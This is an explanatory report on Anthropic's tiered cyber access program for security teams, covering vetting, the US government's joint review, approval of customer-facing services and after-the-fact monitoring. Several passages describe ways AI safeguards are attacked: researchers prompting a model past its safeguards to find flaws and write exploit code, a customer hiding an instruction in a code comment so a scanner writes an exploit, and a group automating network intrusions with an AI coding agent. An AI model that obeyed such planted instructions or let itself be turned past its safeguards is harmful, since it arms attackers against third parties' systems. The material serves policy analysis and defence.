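| CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO accreditation | In the scheme's public directory |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | With the body that issued it |
| OSCP or similar certification | On the issuer's page, if the holder shares a link |
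| SOC 2 Type II report | By reading the full report, which companies rarely publish, and contacting the auditor |
| Client reference | By contacting the client |
| Redacted test report | Hard to check, because the redactions may hide whose systems the team tested |
| Advance authorization of tests | Mostly the applicant's word |
| The six security controls | Mostly the applicant's word |

Anthropic can check identity and skill fairly easily, but permission, the main difference between a tester and an attacker, is harder to check. An in-house team promises that someone will approve each test, but Anthropic doesn't ask to see the approvals. An established testing firm can meet its evidence requirement without making that promise, although Anthropic has another chance to ask when the firm later applies for client work. Once it approves an applicant, Anthropic has to rely on the program's terms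 and on monitoring what members do.

The CVE credit is the easiest proof to check and perhaps the easiest for criminals to get. A group that writes exploits is good at finding flaws, and it could register a company and report one minor flaw to get a credit. AI has also made flaws much easier to find, as Glasswing's results show, so a credit is now weaker evidence of the finder's skill. The one-year rule would delay such a group, but it applies only to firms that have no credit or other standard proof. Anthropic can still reject a firm that looks suspicious, and a reviewer would be right to want more than one credit from an unknown company.

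The routes favor established firms, though less than a list of accreditations would suggest. A large consultancy can probably submit a link to a directory entry it has had for years, while a small firm has to assemble four kinds of evidence or earn a new credential. The security controls also cost a small firm more per person. But a CVE credit takes time and no money, and it is open to firms in countries where CREST accreditation is rare and CHECK is irrelevant. Without that option, the three founders would have had little choice but to wait.

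Researchers outside industry may find it harder to qualify. Anthropic recommends Red Team Access for offensive security researchers, and a university can apply as an organization. But a university lab that studies new ways to exploit software isn't a testing firm or, in most cases, a government team, and it doesn't usually test the university's own network as an in-house red team would. Even a lab that has published many exploits could fit none of the four descriptions.

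## Specialized Access: testers of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers

Specialized Access, the highest tier, has the fewest restrictions and is for teams that attack critical systems with permission. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government. The members of Project Glasswing also joined the tier in October, though many of them do a different kind of work.

### What the tier adds

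Anthropic's December help page lists two kinds of work under Specialized Access: authorized penetration testing and red teaming of critical infrastructure, and research into "the highest-severity techniques." Its examples of critical infrastructure are flight operating systems, power grids and the systems that carry transfers between banks.

Suppose a company runs a regional power grid. Its substations contain protective relays, small computers that open a circuit breaker when they detect a fault. An attacker who reached the relays from the company's office network could cut power to thousands of homes. The company's red team tests for this by looking for a path from the office network to the relays, then checking on a spare relay in a lab whether an attacker who reached it could make it open a breaker. The team might ask Claude to reverse-engineer the relay's software, find a flaw and write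 an exploit for it.

Other grids may use the same relay, so anyone who stole the exploit could cause blackouts far away. Operators keep such equipment for decades and can't easily switch it off to patch it, so the exploit could stay useful for years. Even in this tier, Anthropic forbids physical damage, so the team can't go beyond the lab relay.

Anthropic doesn't say which techniques count as highest-severity. Code that spreads between machines on its own is a plausible example, since a researcher who lost control of it could harm people outside the test. Research alone may not be enough to qualify for Specialized Access, because the rules as written require every applicant to show that it has authority to test critical systems, and university labs rarely have that authority.

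The boundary with Red Team Access is also unclear, because that tier already accepts the in-house red teams of infrastructure operators. The grid company could probably use Red Team Access to test its office network and customer website, and would need Specialized Access only for the relays and the computers that control them. A bank that tests its own servers can probably use Red Team Access too, while the operator of a network that moves money between banks is a better candidate for Specialized Access.

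### What applicants must show

An applicant has to show that it is authorized to test critical systems, and it has to describe the work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic lists acceptable documents for Red Team applicants but not for this tier. The grid company owns its relays, so written approval from the executive responsible for them would be a sensible start. A testing firm would need its client's permission and Anthropic's separate approval for customer work.

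A team can probably describe the blocked work most easily if it gets Red Team Access first and records what Claude refuses. Repeated refusals to analyze relay software, for example, would be more convincing than a single refusal, which may be a false positive. A team that applies for Specialized Access straight away can't edit its application later to add such a record.

An approved organization can give access to up to 25 people, a third of the Red Team limit. API administrators count toward the total, as they do for Red Team Access. Anthropic advises giving this access only to the few people whose work Claude still blocks in Red Team Access. The tier is available on Enterprise plans and through the API, including most large cloud services, but not through coding tools and other third-party apps built on Claude.

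Applicants must attest to all six Red Team security controls and two more. The first addition is single sign-on, where staff log in to Claude through their employer's login system. This makes it easier to cut off access when testers leave, but an intruder who takes over the login system can get into everything connected to it.

The other addition is malware protection on managed devices, which the company controls through central software. This protection often flags a red team's own tools as an attack, so testers usually exempt certain folders or machines from it, where real malware can also hide.

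Anthropic aims to answer Red Team applicants within two weeks, but currently takes longer. It has no target response time for Specialized Access applications, which take even longer because of the joint review.

### The joint review with the US government

Anthropic has published very little about this review except that it examines every organization in depth "in collaboration with the US government." It hasn't named the agency that takes part. In June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) listed the government bodies Anthropic had worked with on an executive order about AI security: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and unnamed national security agencies. Any of them could plausibly help vet applicants, but the list predates the tier.

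Anthropic also hasn't disclosed what the government looks for, whether it can veto an applicant, or who decides if it and Anthropic disagree. Applicants don't know how much of their application officials see, which matters to the grid company because its application has to describe the attacks it wants to practice on its own equipment.

The December help page doesn't mention an appeal process, although the original CVP had an appeal form. A rejected organization can reapply, but this is of little use if the government objected and the applicant doesn't know why.

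In October, Anthropic wrote that it was working with the government to increase the number of eligible organizations in the US and abroad. This suggests that, beyond individual applications, officials have some say in which kinds of organizations can join, and perhaps in which countries.

### How Glasswing's members entered the tier

Anthropic's October help page exempted Glasswing's members from reapproval under the new review "for current models," but didn't specify whether they would need approval for later ones. Mythos 5.2 came out about five weeks afterward. The December page doesn't specify whether members need approval for it, and no longer mentions Glasswing.

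Moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access fits poorly with the tier's description. Anthropic created Glasswing mainly for defensive work, but describes Specialized Access as a tier for organizations that focus on red teaming systemically important infrastructure. A healthcare company that joined Glasswing in June gets Specialized Access, while a similar company applying today for the same work would probably get Defense Access.

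Some Glasswing members do fit. Anthropic expected the project's work to include penetration testing, and in June it named safety testers among its priorities for further growth. Members such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation also maintain software used by banks, hospitals and power companies. An exploit that gives an attacker complete control of any Linux server could do as much harm as one for a relay, so research on it might well count as work on the highest-severity techniques.

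Anthropic gives no reason for the transfer. One likely reason is that a lower tier might have blocked work that members were already doing with Mythos. Another is that reviewing all the members again might have added little, since the government had already been involved in choosing many of them. Anthropic added its 150 new partners in June after several weeks of collaboration with the government and others, and later that month the government approved a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5.

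Even so, the transfer gave the least restricted access to many organizations that may not need it, and each one is another place where a thief or a dishonest employee could obtain it. Members can reduce this risk by giving most of their staff Defense Access instead, as Anthropic advises new applicants to do. Anthropic hasn't said whether the 25-user limit applies to these members.

### The suspension of June 2026

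Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners on June 9. Three days later, the U.S. government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

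A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the order came from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports.

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The report concerned Fable, but the order also covered Mythos, which uses the same underlying model.

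Anthropic thought the order was out of proportion. It reported that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the researchers had bypassed a safeguard without gaining access to any especially dangerous capability. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, and the government hasn't published a technical case of its own. But Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extremely strong.

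Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to resolve the dispute. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, which Bove (2026) in Fortune put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

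Neither the October nor the December help page connects the suspension to the joint review, and Reuters' report in Claims Journal on the new tiers doesn't mention it. The government also became involved earlier. Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with officials in April, and it consulted the government on the Glasswing expansion ten days before the order.

The way Mythos returned does resemble the later review, though. On June 30, three months before it announced Specialized Access, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The export controls were gone by then, so Anthropic was consulting officials about who could have the model even though it no longer needed an export license.

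### Whether the government should help decide

The best argument for a joint review is that the government knows things Anthropic doesn't. A company that claims to test power grids could have a real website, a valid registration and skilled staff, and still be a front for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic might find nothing wrong with it, but an intelligence agency might recognize its owners. Regulators also know who runs the country's critical systems and can confirm who has authority to test them.

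The Trump administration has pushed for this kind of cooperation. In a June memo, President Trump told security agencies to set up a partnership with leading AI companies by October to share threat intelligence and conduct red teaming together, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. The National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Energy were to take part. The joint review may draw on that partnership, but Anthropic hasn't said so.

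Anthropic accepts a large role for the government. While objecting to the June order, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In April, it had argued that governments are essential to assessing the national security risks of AI.

These arguments are weaker for applicants abroad. US officials may know whether a Swedish company has links to a hostile state, but they have no authority over Sweden's grid, and a Swedish regulator would be better placed to confirm who may test it. Bove reported that Lutnick said in June he wanted to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Those interests won't always match Sweden's.

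Many organizations are in this position. Glasswing's new partners in June came from countries including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and Sweden, according to a Financial Times report cited in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*. Ten days after Anthropic announced the expansion, the US government barred foreigners from Mythos 5, and when it began to ease the ban, American organizations got access first. A foreign grid operator that relies on Mythos for its tests could lose access again over a dispute that doesn't involve it. It may also hesitate to let another country's officials read about its grid's weak points.

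American teams have a related problem, since some of their testers may be foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The firm advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

The other main objection is secrecy, which can be judged by Anthropic's own standard. In June, Anthropic argued that the power to block a deployment should belong to a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Later that month, it called for a "durable, transparent process" that would give defenders certainty about their access to powerful models. Both statements concerned the government's control over releases, but a power company waiting for approval needs certainty just as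 much, and the joint review provides very little.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a hostile applicant could use detailed criteria to prepare a convincing application. But Anthropic and the government could name the agency involved, say who makes the final decision and offer an appeal without really helping such an applicant.

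## Security firms that use Claude for customers

A penetration testing firm works on its customers' systems, but no tier by itself lets it use Claude for that work. Every tier covers what Anthropic calls "internal use", which is security work on a member's own code, products and infrastructure. Security work for customers, or a product that customers use, is external use and needs separate approval. A firm can request this approval only after it has joined the program.

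### Why a tier stops at the member's own systems

Anthropic doesn't explain this rule, but it fits what the vetting can check. When a hospital applies, Anthropic learns who the hospital is and what its security team does, and the hospital clearly has authority over its own servers. When a security firm with 200 clients applies, Anthropic learns just as much about the firm but nothing about the clients. One client might order a test of a competitor's network. Another might use the firm's code scanner to look for flaws in stolen source code.

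Bug bounty research doesn't fit the rule neatly because bounty hunters always work on someone else's software. In October, Anthropic invited them to apply but described the access as covering only an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. Read literally, that description excluded almost all of their work. The December page fixes this by counting independent bounty research and coordinated disclosure as internal use. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the developer time to fix it before publishing.

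The exception makes sense because a company that runs a bounty program has already published its permission, and the results go to the company that owns the flawed software. Whether the exception applies depends on who the researcher is working for. If an employee of a security firm looks for flaws in a router on the firm's own initiative, follows the manufacturer's bounty rules and reports what she finds, that is internal use. The same work is external use if the manufacturer hires the firm to do it.

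### Managed services, constrained products and unconstrained products

Anthropic sorts external use by who prompts the model and who sees its raw output. This follows from its August argument that direct access to a model carries the most risk.

| Kind of external use | Who prompts Claude? | Can customers see raw output? | October 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The firm's staff | No | Open | Open |
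| Constrained product | The firm's software | No | Firms could only express interest | Open for Defense Access |
| Unconstrained product | Possibly the customer | Possibly | Firms could only express interest | Not available |

In a managed service, the firm's employees use Claude and give the customer finished work, such as a report of findings or patched code. The December definition also requires employees to review this work first, so a consultancy that forwards Claude's reports unread doesn't qualify.

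A product is something the firm has built on Claude for customers to use. Anthropic's October page counted a scanner as a product even if customers could only start it or change its settings. A product is constrained if customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. Otherwise it is unconstrained, so a tool with no chat box is still unconstrained if it shows customers Claude's answers as written.

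"Raw output" presumably covers only some of what Claude writes, since otherwise a scanner could never suggest a patch. Anthropic describes the results from its own scanning tool, Claude Security, as detailed findings rather than raw output. For each flaw, the tool gives a category from a standard list of software weaknesses, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. A vendor whose scanner reports flaws in a similar format is probably safe, while one that displays paragraphs of Claude's reasoning may not be.

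A customer could still misuse a constrained product. The customer chooses which code the scanner reads, and could hide an instruction in a comment for Claude to write a working exploit where the suggested fix should go. In August, Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had measures to keep the model within its intended task, but it didn't describe them. This risk may be why constrained products opened later than managed services and only for Defense Access. Anthropic also requires data retention for constrained products, even though some members are exempt from it for internal use.

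In October, a company that sells security software could only leave a one-line product description, a name and an email address, and wait. It can now submit a full application for a constrained product. Anthropic hasn't said when it will accept full applications for unconstrained products.

### The application

An owner or administrator of the firm's approved account applies through Anthropic's Verification Portal. Each service or product needs its own application, but the rules don't require one per client, so a firm that sells the same kind of test to 200 clients needs one approval.

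For a managed service, the firm explains how the service runs, who operates Claude and what customers receive. For a constrained product, it explains what the product does, who uses it and how, and provides links. Both applications require a security contact and the name and title of a company officer who signs off. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a senior executive can commit the company, which an engineer can't, and would find it hard to claim later that management didn't know.

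This requirement is awkward for freelancers. A bug bounty hunter approved as an individual has no company officer to name, and the help page doesn't say whether she can apply for external use. If a shop wanted to hire her, she might have to register a company and join the program again as a business.

The firm also has to accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. The help page doesn't summarize the addendum's terms, so a firm should read them before promising anything to customers. In October, applicants for managed services also had to confirm "six security commitments," which the page didn't list. Red Team Access also requires six security controls, but Anthropic didn't say whether they were the same six. The December instructions mention only confirming "the terms."

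Anthropic aims to answer applications in about a week. A firm can't edit or withdraw its application, so before applying it should settle details such as how a scanner displays its results.

Serving customers without approval breaks the program's terms and is grounds for removal. A firm that used its tier for one unapproved client test could therefore lose the access it needs to protect its own systems.

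Firms that use the API can avoid this by keeping internal work in a workspace with program access and customer work in another without it. Team plans can't separate the two, so Anthropic tells members on those plans not to use the same Claude organization to serve customers until Anthropic has approved the service or product. Read strictly, this rule covers even client work that public Claude models would allow. A small consultancy on a Team plan would need a second Claude organization, outside the program, to continue that work.

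### A testing firm's three plans

Suppose the three-person testing firm described earlier has earned its CVE credit and now has Red Team Access. It can use Claude to attack its own network, but its founders also want to use Claude for customers.

First, a chain of dental clinics asks the firm to test its network. The firm needs approval for a managed service, in which the three testers operate Claude and clients receive a written report. Anthropic doesn't restrict managed services to a particular tier, so the testers should be able to do the offensive work that Red Team Access allows. They might use Claude to find a route from a receptionist's computer to the patient records and build an exploit to prove the route works.

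Anthropic approves the service rather than the dental chain, so the firm has to confirm that the chain controls the network and that the person ordering the test has the authority to order it. The firm should also be careful about handing over a working exploit, which would give a dangerous tool to people Anthropic hasn't vetted. Anthropic's examples of finished work are a findings report and patched code, and it doesn't say whether an exploit would count.

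Next, the founders want to sell a scanner that clients can run every night without a tester present. The firm must submit a second application for this constrained product, and it can't use its Red Team Access because Anthropic accepts such products only for Defense Access. The scanner could find flaws and confirm that they are real, but it couldn't develop reliable exploits or imitate an intruder moving through the network. The firm therefore can't turn its full testing service into an automatic product with the same access.

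Finally, clients who read the scanner's results want to ask Claude questions themselves, such as whether an attacker could use a particular flaw to reach the payroll system. Adding a chat box for this would make the product unconstrained, and the firm can't get approval for an unconstrained product.

The firm could instead build the chat box on a public Claude model in a workspace outside the program. That model could help clients patch known flaws, but it might refuse to explain how an attack would work. As part of the managed service, clients could also send their questions to a tester, who would investigate with Claude and write an answer. But if the tester only pasted the questions into Claude and sent back the replies, clients would in effect be prompting the model. A client with its own security team could apply for Defense Access itself.

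### What membership meant in summer 2026

Many security companies announced in summer 2026 that they had joined the program. Anthropic's July help page offered a separate form for companies that used Claude in products for their customers and wanted to know whether their platforms could take part, but it didn't otherwise distinguish internal from external use.

A member's permitted uses depended largely on what it had told Anthropic. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that a member received on September 2 and posted online, allowed "the cyber use cases you described" in one Claude organization. Anthropic could narrow or withdraw the access if the member went beyond those uses. The email didn't mention customers, so a firm that had described client work in its application could reasonably assume that its approval covered that work.

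The penetration testing company BreachLock seems to have understood its approval this way. In July, BreachLock (2026) wrote that its researchers would face fewer interruptions when "building proof-of-concept exploits for client engagements," and that Anthropic had limited the access to the use case it described. A new member would need Red Team Access and approval for a managed service to do this work.

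Cymulate, which sells software that tests customers' defenses with simulated attacks, described a more indirect use. Its research lab would use Claude to study attacks and improve the simulations, and customers would receive the results without interacting with the model. This looks like internal use under the current rules, because the lab is working on the company's own product. But Anthropic doesn't directly address products that are made with Claude's help but don't run on it.

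Cycode wrote that verified access strengthened its whole platform, including an AI agent that checks whether flaws in customers' code are exploitable. The company didn't say whether the agent itself ran with reduced safeguards or whether its engineers only used the access to improve the agent. If the agent did run with reduced safeguards, a new member selling a similar agent would need approval for a product, and no such approval was available in October.

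Existing members kept their old terms for the models they already used, so the new rules may not apply to everything these companies do. A firm with approved client work could presumably continue it on Opus 4.8, but it would need managed-service approval to do the same work with Opus 5.5 or Mythos.

Announcements under the new terms can be more precise. Distronode (2026), a Canadian telecommunications company that joined in November, identified its tier as Defense Access and limited its use to "its own code, products and systems." Distronode also sells an AI receptionist that can run on Claude, but it said this service is separate from its program access.

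Some members have presented their acceptance as a mark of quality. BreachLock called it a "clear, independent validation" of how the company works. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* is more careful. It says membership doesn't prove that one product is better than another, and notes that the program has no official public list of members. Customers therefore can't look up a vendor's claim and would have to ask the vendor for proof of its tier and of Anthropic's approval for the specific service.

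## Checks and monitoring that apply to every tier

Applicants for all three tiers use Anthropic's Verification Portal. The higher tiers require more evidence, but the identity check, the rules on reapplying and most of the monitoring are the same for everyone.

### Submitting an application

Suppose the regional bank described earlier applies for Red Team Access. Its red team leader may not be able to submit the application because, according to Anthropic's December help page, only an owner of the organization's Claude account or, for API customers, an administrator of its Claude Console account can do so. The person whose identity Anthropic checks may therefore do no security work.

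An "organization" here is an account, and one company can have several. If a bank's analysts chat with Claude and its programs use the API, those are two organizations, and the bank has to apply for each. A company that applied from the wrong account has to apply again or ask its Anthropic account team for help. Customers who get Claude through a cloud provider also have to run a command that links their cloud account and proves they administer it.

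The applicant then chooses to verify as a business or as an individual. A freelancer who owns a registered company should think about this choice before applying, because individuals can get only Defense Access and applicants can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it.

Finally, the bank's administrator names the tier, describes the team's work and how it will use Claude, attests to the security controls, adds any evidence the tier requires and accepts the terms. In late October, Anthropic chose the tier itself, placing each applicant in the highest one that the applicant's information supported. When applicants name a tier, reviewers can compare it with the work they describe. A company that asks for Red Team Access but describes only sorting alerts has probably picked the wrong tier or left something out.

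### The identity check

An outside company, Persona Identities, runs the identity check. According to the August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona accepts a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card from most countries. It rejects scans, photocopies, employee badges and digital IDs stored on a phone. It may also ask for a live selfie, which makes a stolen passport harder to use. Someone applying on behalf of an organization provides its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own ID.

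Checks often fail because of simple mistakes, such as a blurry photo or a mistyped registration number. Applicants get several attempts, after which they can contact Anthropic through a help form.

A successful check shows that the applicant is probably a real person with the stated name and that the organization is registered, but not that either is honest. A criminal group could pay someone with a clean record to register a company and present a passport. The check still makes it harder to return after a ban, because the group would need a new person each time, not just a new email address.

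Persona, not Anthropic, stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use them to train models. It may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal process. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reported that Persona also collects templates of facial geometry, which count as biometric data. If these leak, a researcher can't change her face the way she could change a password. She also has to trust a company she didn't choose, although Anthropic would have had to hold the same documents if it had checked her identity itself.

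### Grounds for refusal

Anthropic's October help page listed five factors that could lead it to refuse an organization:

- **The nature of the work.** The program is for defense, and an organization whose main business lies elsewhere may not be eligible.
- **Verification.** Anthropic has to be able to confirm who the organization is and what it does.
- **The organization's environment.** Anthropic considers local law and regulation, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities, and the risk that someone compels the organization to give access.
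- **Whom the work serves.** Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.
- **The tier.** Requirements rise with the level of access, up to the joint review with the US government for Specialized Access.

The third factor can count against an honest applicant. Suppose a security firm has skilled staff and a clean record, but its government can order local companies to hand over their tools or carry out work in secret. The firm might have no lawful way to refuse. Anthropic didn't name any countries, so a firm abroad can't tell in advance how much its location will matter.

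The caution about military, intelligence and law enforcement customers has a similar basis, since the capabilities could be used for another purpose. A bank that pays for an exploit usually wants to fix the underlying flaw, while an intelligence agency might keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. A contractor could use Claude to find the flaw for a defensive project and later sell the exploit to the agency.

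Anthropic described this as caution rather than a ban, and limited it to organizations that "primarily" serve these customers. It doesn't seem to apply to a testing firm with one police contract among fifty clients. It also doesn't exclude government defenders, since the December page gives government red teams a separate way to provide evidence.

The December page no longer has the list. Some of its content remains elsewhere, such as in the evidence requirements and tier descriptions, but the passages about an applicant's legal environment and its military, intelligence or law enforcement customers are gone. Anthropic hasn't announced a change of policy, so a defense contractor would be unwise to assume that Anthropic is no longer cautious about such customers. The removal mainly hurts rejected applicants. Anthropic promises to email a decision or a request for more information, but it doesn't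 promise to give reasons, and a rejected firm can no longer check a published list for the likely one.

### Review times

Anthropic has changed its targets several times. The Russian-language report *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude* (Antipov, 2026) gives the targets announced on October 6, and Blanco reported the same ones. The other targets come from successive versions of the help page.

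| Date | Target |
|---|---|
| July 2026, before the tiers | Two business days |
| October 6 | A few days for Defense Access, a few weeks for Red Team Access |
| Late October | Seven business days for any application |
| December | Two days for Defense Access, two weeks for Red Team Access, none for Specialized Access, about a week for services and products for customers |

Anthropic could meet its late October target by requesting more information within seven business days, without reaching a decision. A request for more information also meets the December targets. Anthropic attributes the current Red Team delays to high demand and asks applicants not to reapply or contact support when a review runs late.

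Two days is enough time to check an ID, look up a business registration and read a short description of someone's work, but it leaves little time for deeper checks. Defense Access therefore depends heavily on its tighter blocks and on monitoring. Members who use Mythos through a cloud provider get access about five business days after approval.

While they wait, the bank and the three-person testing firm can use Defense Access if they qualify, and an applicant for Specialized Access can get a lower tier. If the bank's Red Team application fails, the bank keeps any tier it was granted and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying mainly to applicants whose circumstances have changed or who have stronger evidence.

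### Who gets access inside an organization

Approval alone usually doesn't give anyone access, because an administrator still has to assign it. On an Enterprise plan, this requires a custom role, so employees with one of Claude's built-in roles don't get access even if they belong to the approved team. On most cloud services, the administrator turns on the tier for each linked account.

Anthropic advises members to treat each tier like any other privileged access and keep it in its own workspace, role or cloud account. This limits how many people could misuse it. It should also help with investigations, because if a workspace has eight named testers, investigators have only eight people to ask about suspicious activity there.

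Members can add people later without a new application, up to the tier's limit, but everyone they add must meet the tier's security requirements. Anthropic verifies the administrator but doesn't ask each tester for ID. It relies on the organization to know its own staff, which is one reason Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for background checks.

### Monitoring after approval

Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse afterward. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and by default the program also requires that people can review the flags. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review, which is why most Bedrock customers can't join. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, members must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location they use.

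Review after the fact matters more for members than for ordinary users, because Anthropic blocks fewer of the members' requests. Suppose a dishonest tester at the bank asks Claude to scan a range of addresses on Monday, write an exploit on Wednesday and search a captured database on Friday. Each request is normal for a red team, and a reviewer would need the whole week's record to see that the addresses belong to a hospital in another country.

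An organization that already has a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the program for internal work without Anthropic keeping the organization's prompts and outputs (zero data retention). The help page doesn't explain who qualifies for an exemption, though it tells Bedrock customers to ask their account team about one. Without stored conversations, Anthropic presumably has to rely on its real-time classifiers and on what it knew about the organization beforehand.

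Anthropic plans to offer a middle option called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Blanco reported that Anthropic promised in October to offer it "later this fall". In early December, it still wasn't generally available, and members could only register interest. The help page doesn't explain how Anthropic would review a flag when the customer holds the data, or what would stop a dishonest customer from deleting the evidence first.

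If Anthropic finds a problem, it can narrow or withdraw a member's access. The October page reserved this right without conditions. The December page ties it to activity that violates Anthropic's policies, but leaves the judgment to Anthropic's "sole discretion." The December page mentions no notice period, so a hospital could lose access without warning during a ransomware attack because a reviewer misread a responder's questions. Members are safer if their responders also know how to use other tools. Anthropic has an appeal form for people whose accounts it bans, but the program's help page offers none for members who lose only their program access.

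### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

Anthropic hasn't published the rules its reviewers use, but a study of past misuse shows what worries it most. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study recorded 13,873 actions by these accounts and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques.

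Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and how much damage the user did or could have done. The researchers added the parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one part was missing. With addition, someone who built working malware with Claude still scores points even if nobody has found a victim.

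The most common activity was writing malware, which 560 of the accounts did. But preparation of this kind was about equally common among the most and least dangerous users, so it was a poor indicator of risk. The strongest indicator of high risk was lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a network after breaking in. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The riskiest users also asked more often for help copying stored passwords, packing up stolen data and installing web shells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely.

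A user's apparent technical skill was a weak predictor of risk, with a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user tried was no better, at 0.27. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, reached the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each tried. It differed from them in its degree of automation. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to ordinary penetration testing software and let Claude break into networks, move through them and choose what data to take, largely on its own.

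The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found more low- and mid-skill users asking for help inside live networks than before.

Anthropic used the results to expand its detection systems, which now look for the techniques associated with high scores. It is also developing ways to spot attacks that an AI agent runs over many steps.

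The findings are easier to apply to the public than to members of the program. Lateral movement and copying stored passwords are routine work for a red team, and a modern team may well automate them much as GTG-1002 did. A detector trained on these signs would constantly flag honest testers. In Red Team Access, a reviewer learns more from knowing whose network the tester is in, which the study doesn't address. The signs should be more useful in Defense Access, where a responder may ask how an intruder could move through a hospital's network but has much less reason to have Claude do it.

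The study also has no comparison group of legitimate security workers, so it shows which offenders Anthropic considers worst but not how to tell an offender from a legitimate worker. It covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and had detailed records of, and more careful criminals may behave differently. The score includes Anthropic's own judgment of what is dangerous, so its link with lateral movement is not fully independent of that judgment. The study period ended before the program began, so the study contains no evidence about how often members misuse their access.

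### Privacy and the need to detect misuse

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described the program as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring to get Claude without its filters. Every tier keeps some filters, but security teams do accept closer monitoring than most customers would in exchange for fewer of them.

A hospital's incident responder may paste in logs that contain patients' names and staff passwords. A red team's conversations may include a map of the company's network, a list of unfixed flaws and working exploits for some of them. An intruder who got into Anthropic's stored data could learn how to attack many members. Testing firms' contracts often forbid them to share a client's data with outsiders, so they may need the client's consent before they use Claude.

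Members can remove passwords and names before they paste anything in, but this precaution has limits. An analyst trying to work out which account an intruder used can't delete all the account names. An agent that reads files on its own may also send Claude things that nobody chose to share.

The case for retaining records is that Anthropic would otherwise learn of much misuse only from the victims. Vetting can't catch a tester who turns dishonest after approval or a thief using an honest tester's account, and neither can blocks if the member's tier allows the work. This seems reason enough to require stored records for Red Team Access and Specialized Access, where a single member could produce exploits that work against thousands of strangers.

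The arguments are more evenly balanced for Defense Access. An open-source maintainer who validates flaws in public code loses little privacy, since anyone can already read the code. A hospital could lose far more, and its permitted work is less dangerous than a red team's. But Defense Access has the quickest vetting, no default limit on users and, until December 15, the weakest login rules, so stolen or fraudulent accounts are probably more likely there than in the other tiers.

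The exemptions weaken Anthropic's argument somewhat. If it can trust certain customers with Mythos and reduced safeguards without keeping their data, retention isn't strictly necessary for every member. It may know those customers unusually well, but it doesn't tell other members how to earn the same trust. Anthropic could also make retention easier to accept, without losing the ability to investigate, by publishing the retention period and who may read a flagged conversation. The program's help page includes neither, and a hospital's lawyers would want to know both before agreeing.

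### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI also restricts some of its cyber capabilities to people it has vetted. On April 30, two weeks after the original CVP launched, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders through its existing Trusted Access for Cyber program, according to AppSec Santa. In May, The Hacker News (2026) compared the CVP with Daybreak, an OpenAI initiative that gave defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work. GPT-5.5-Cyber, like Mythos Preview, wasn't open to the public.

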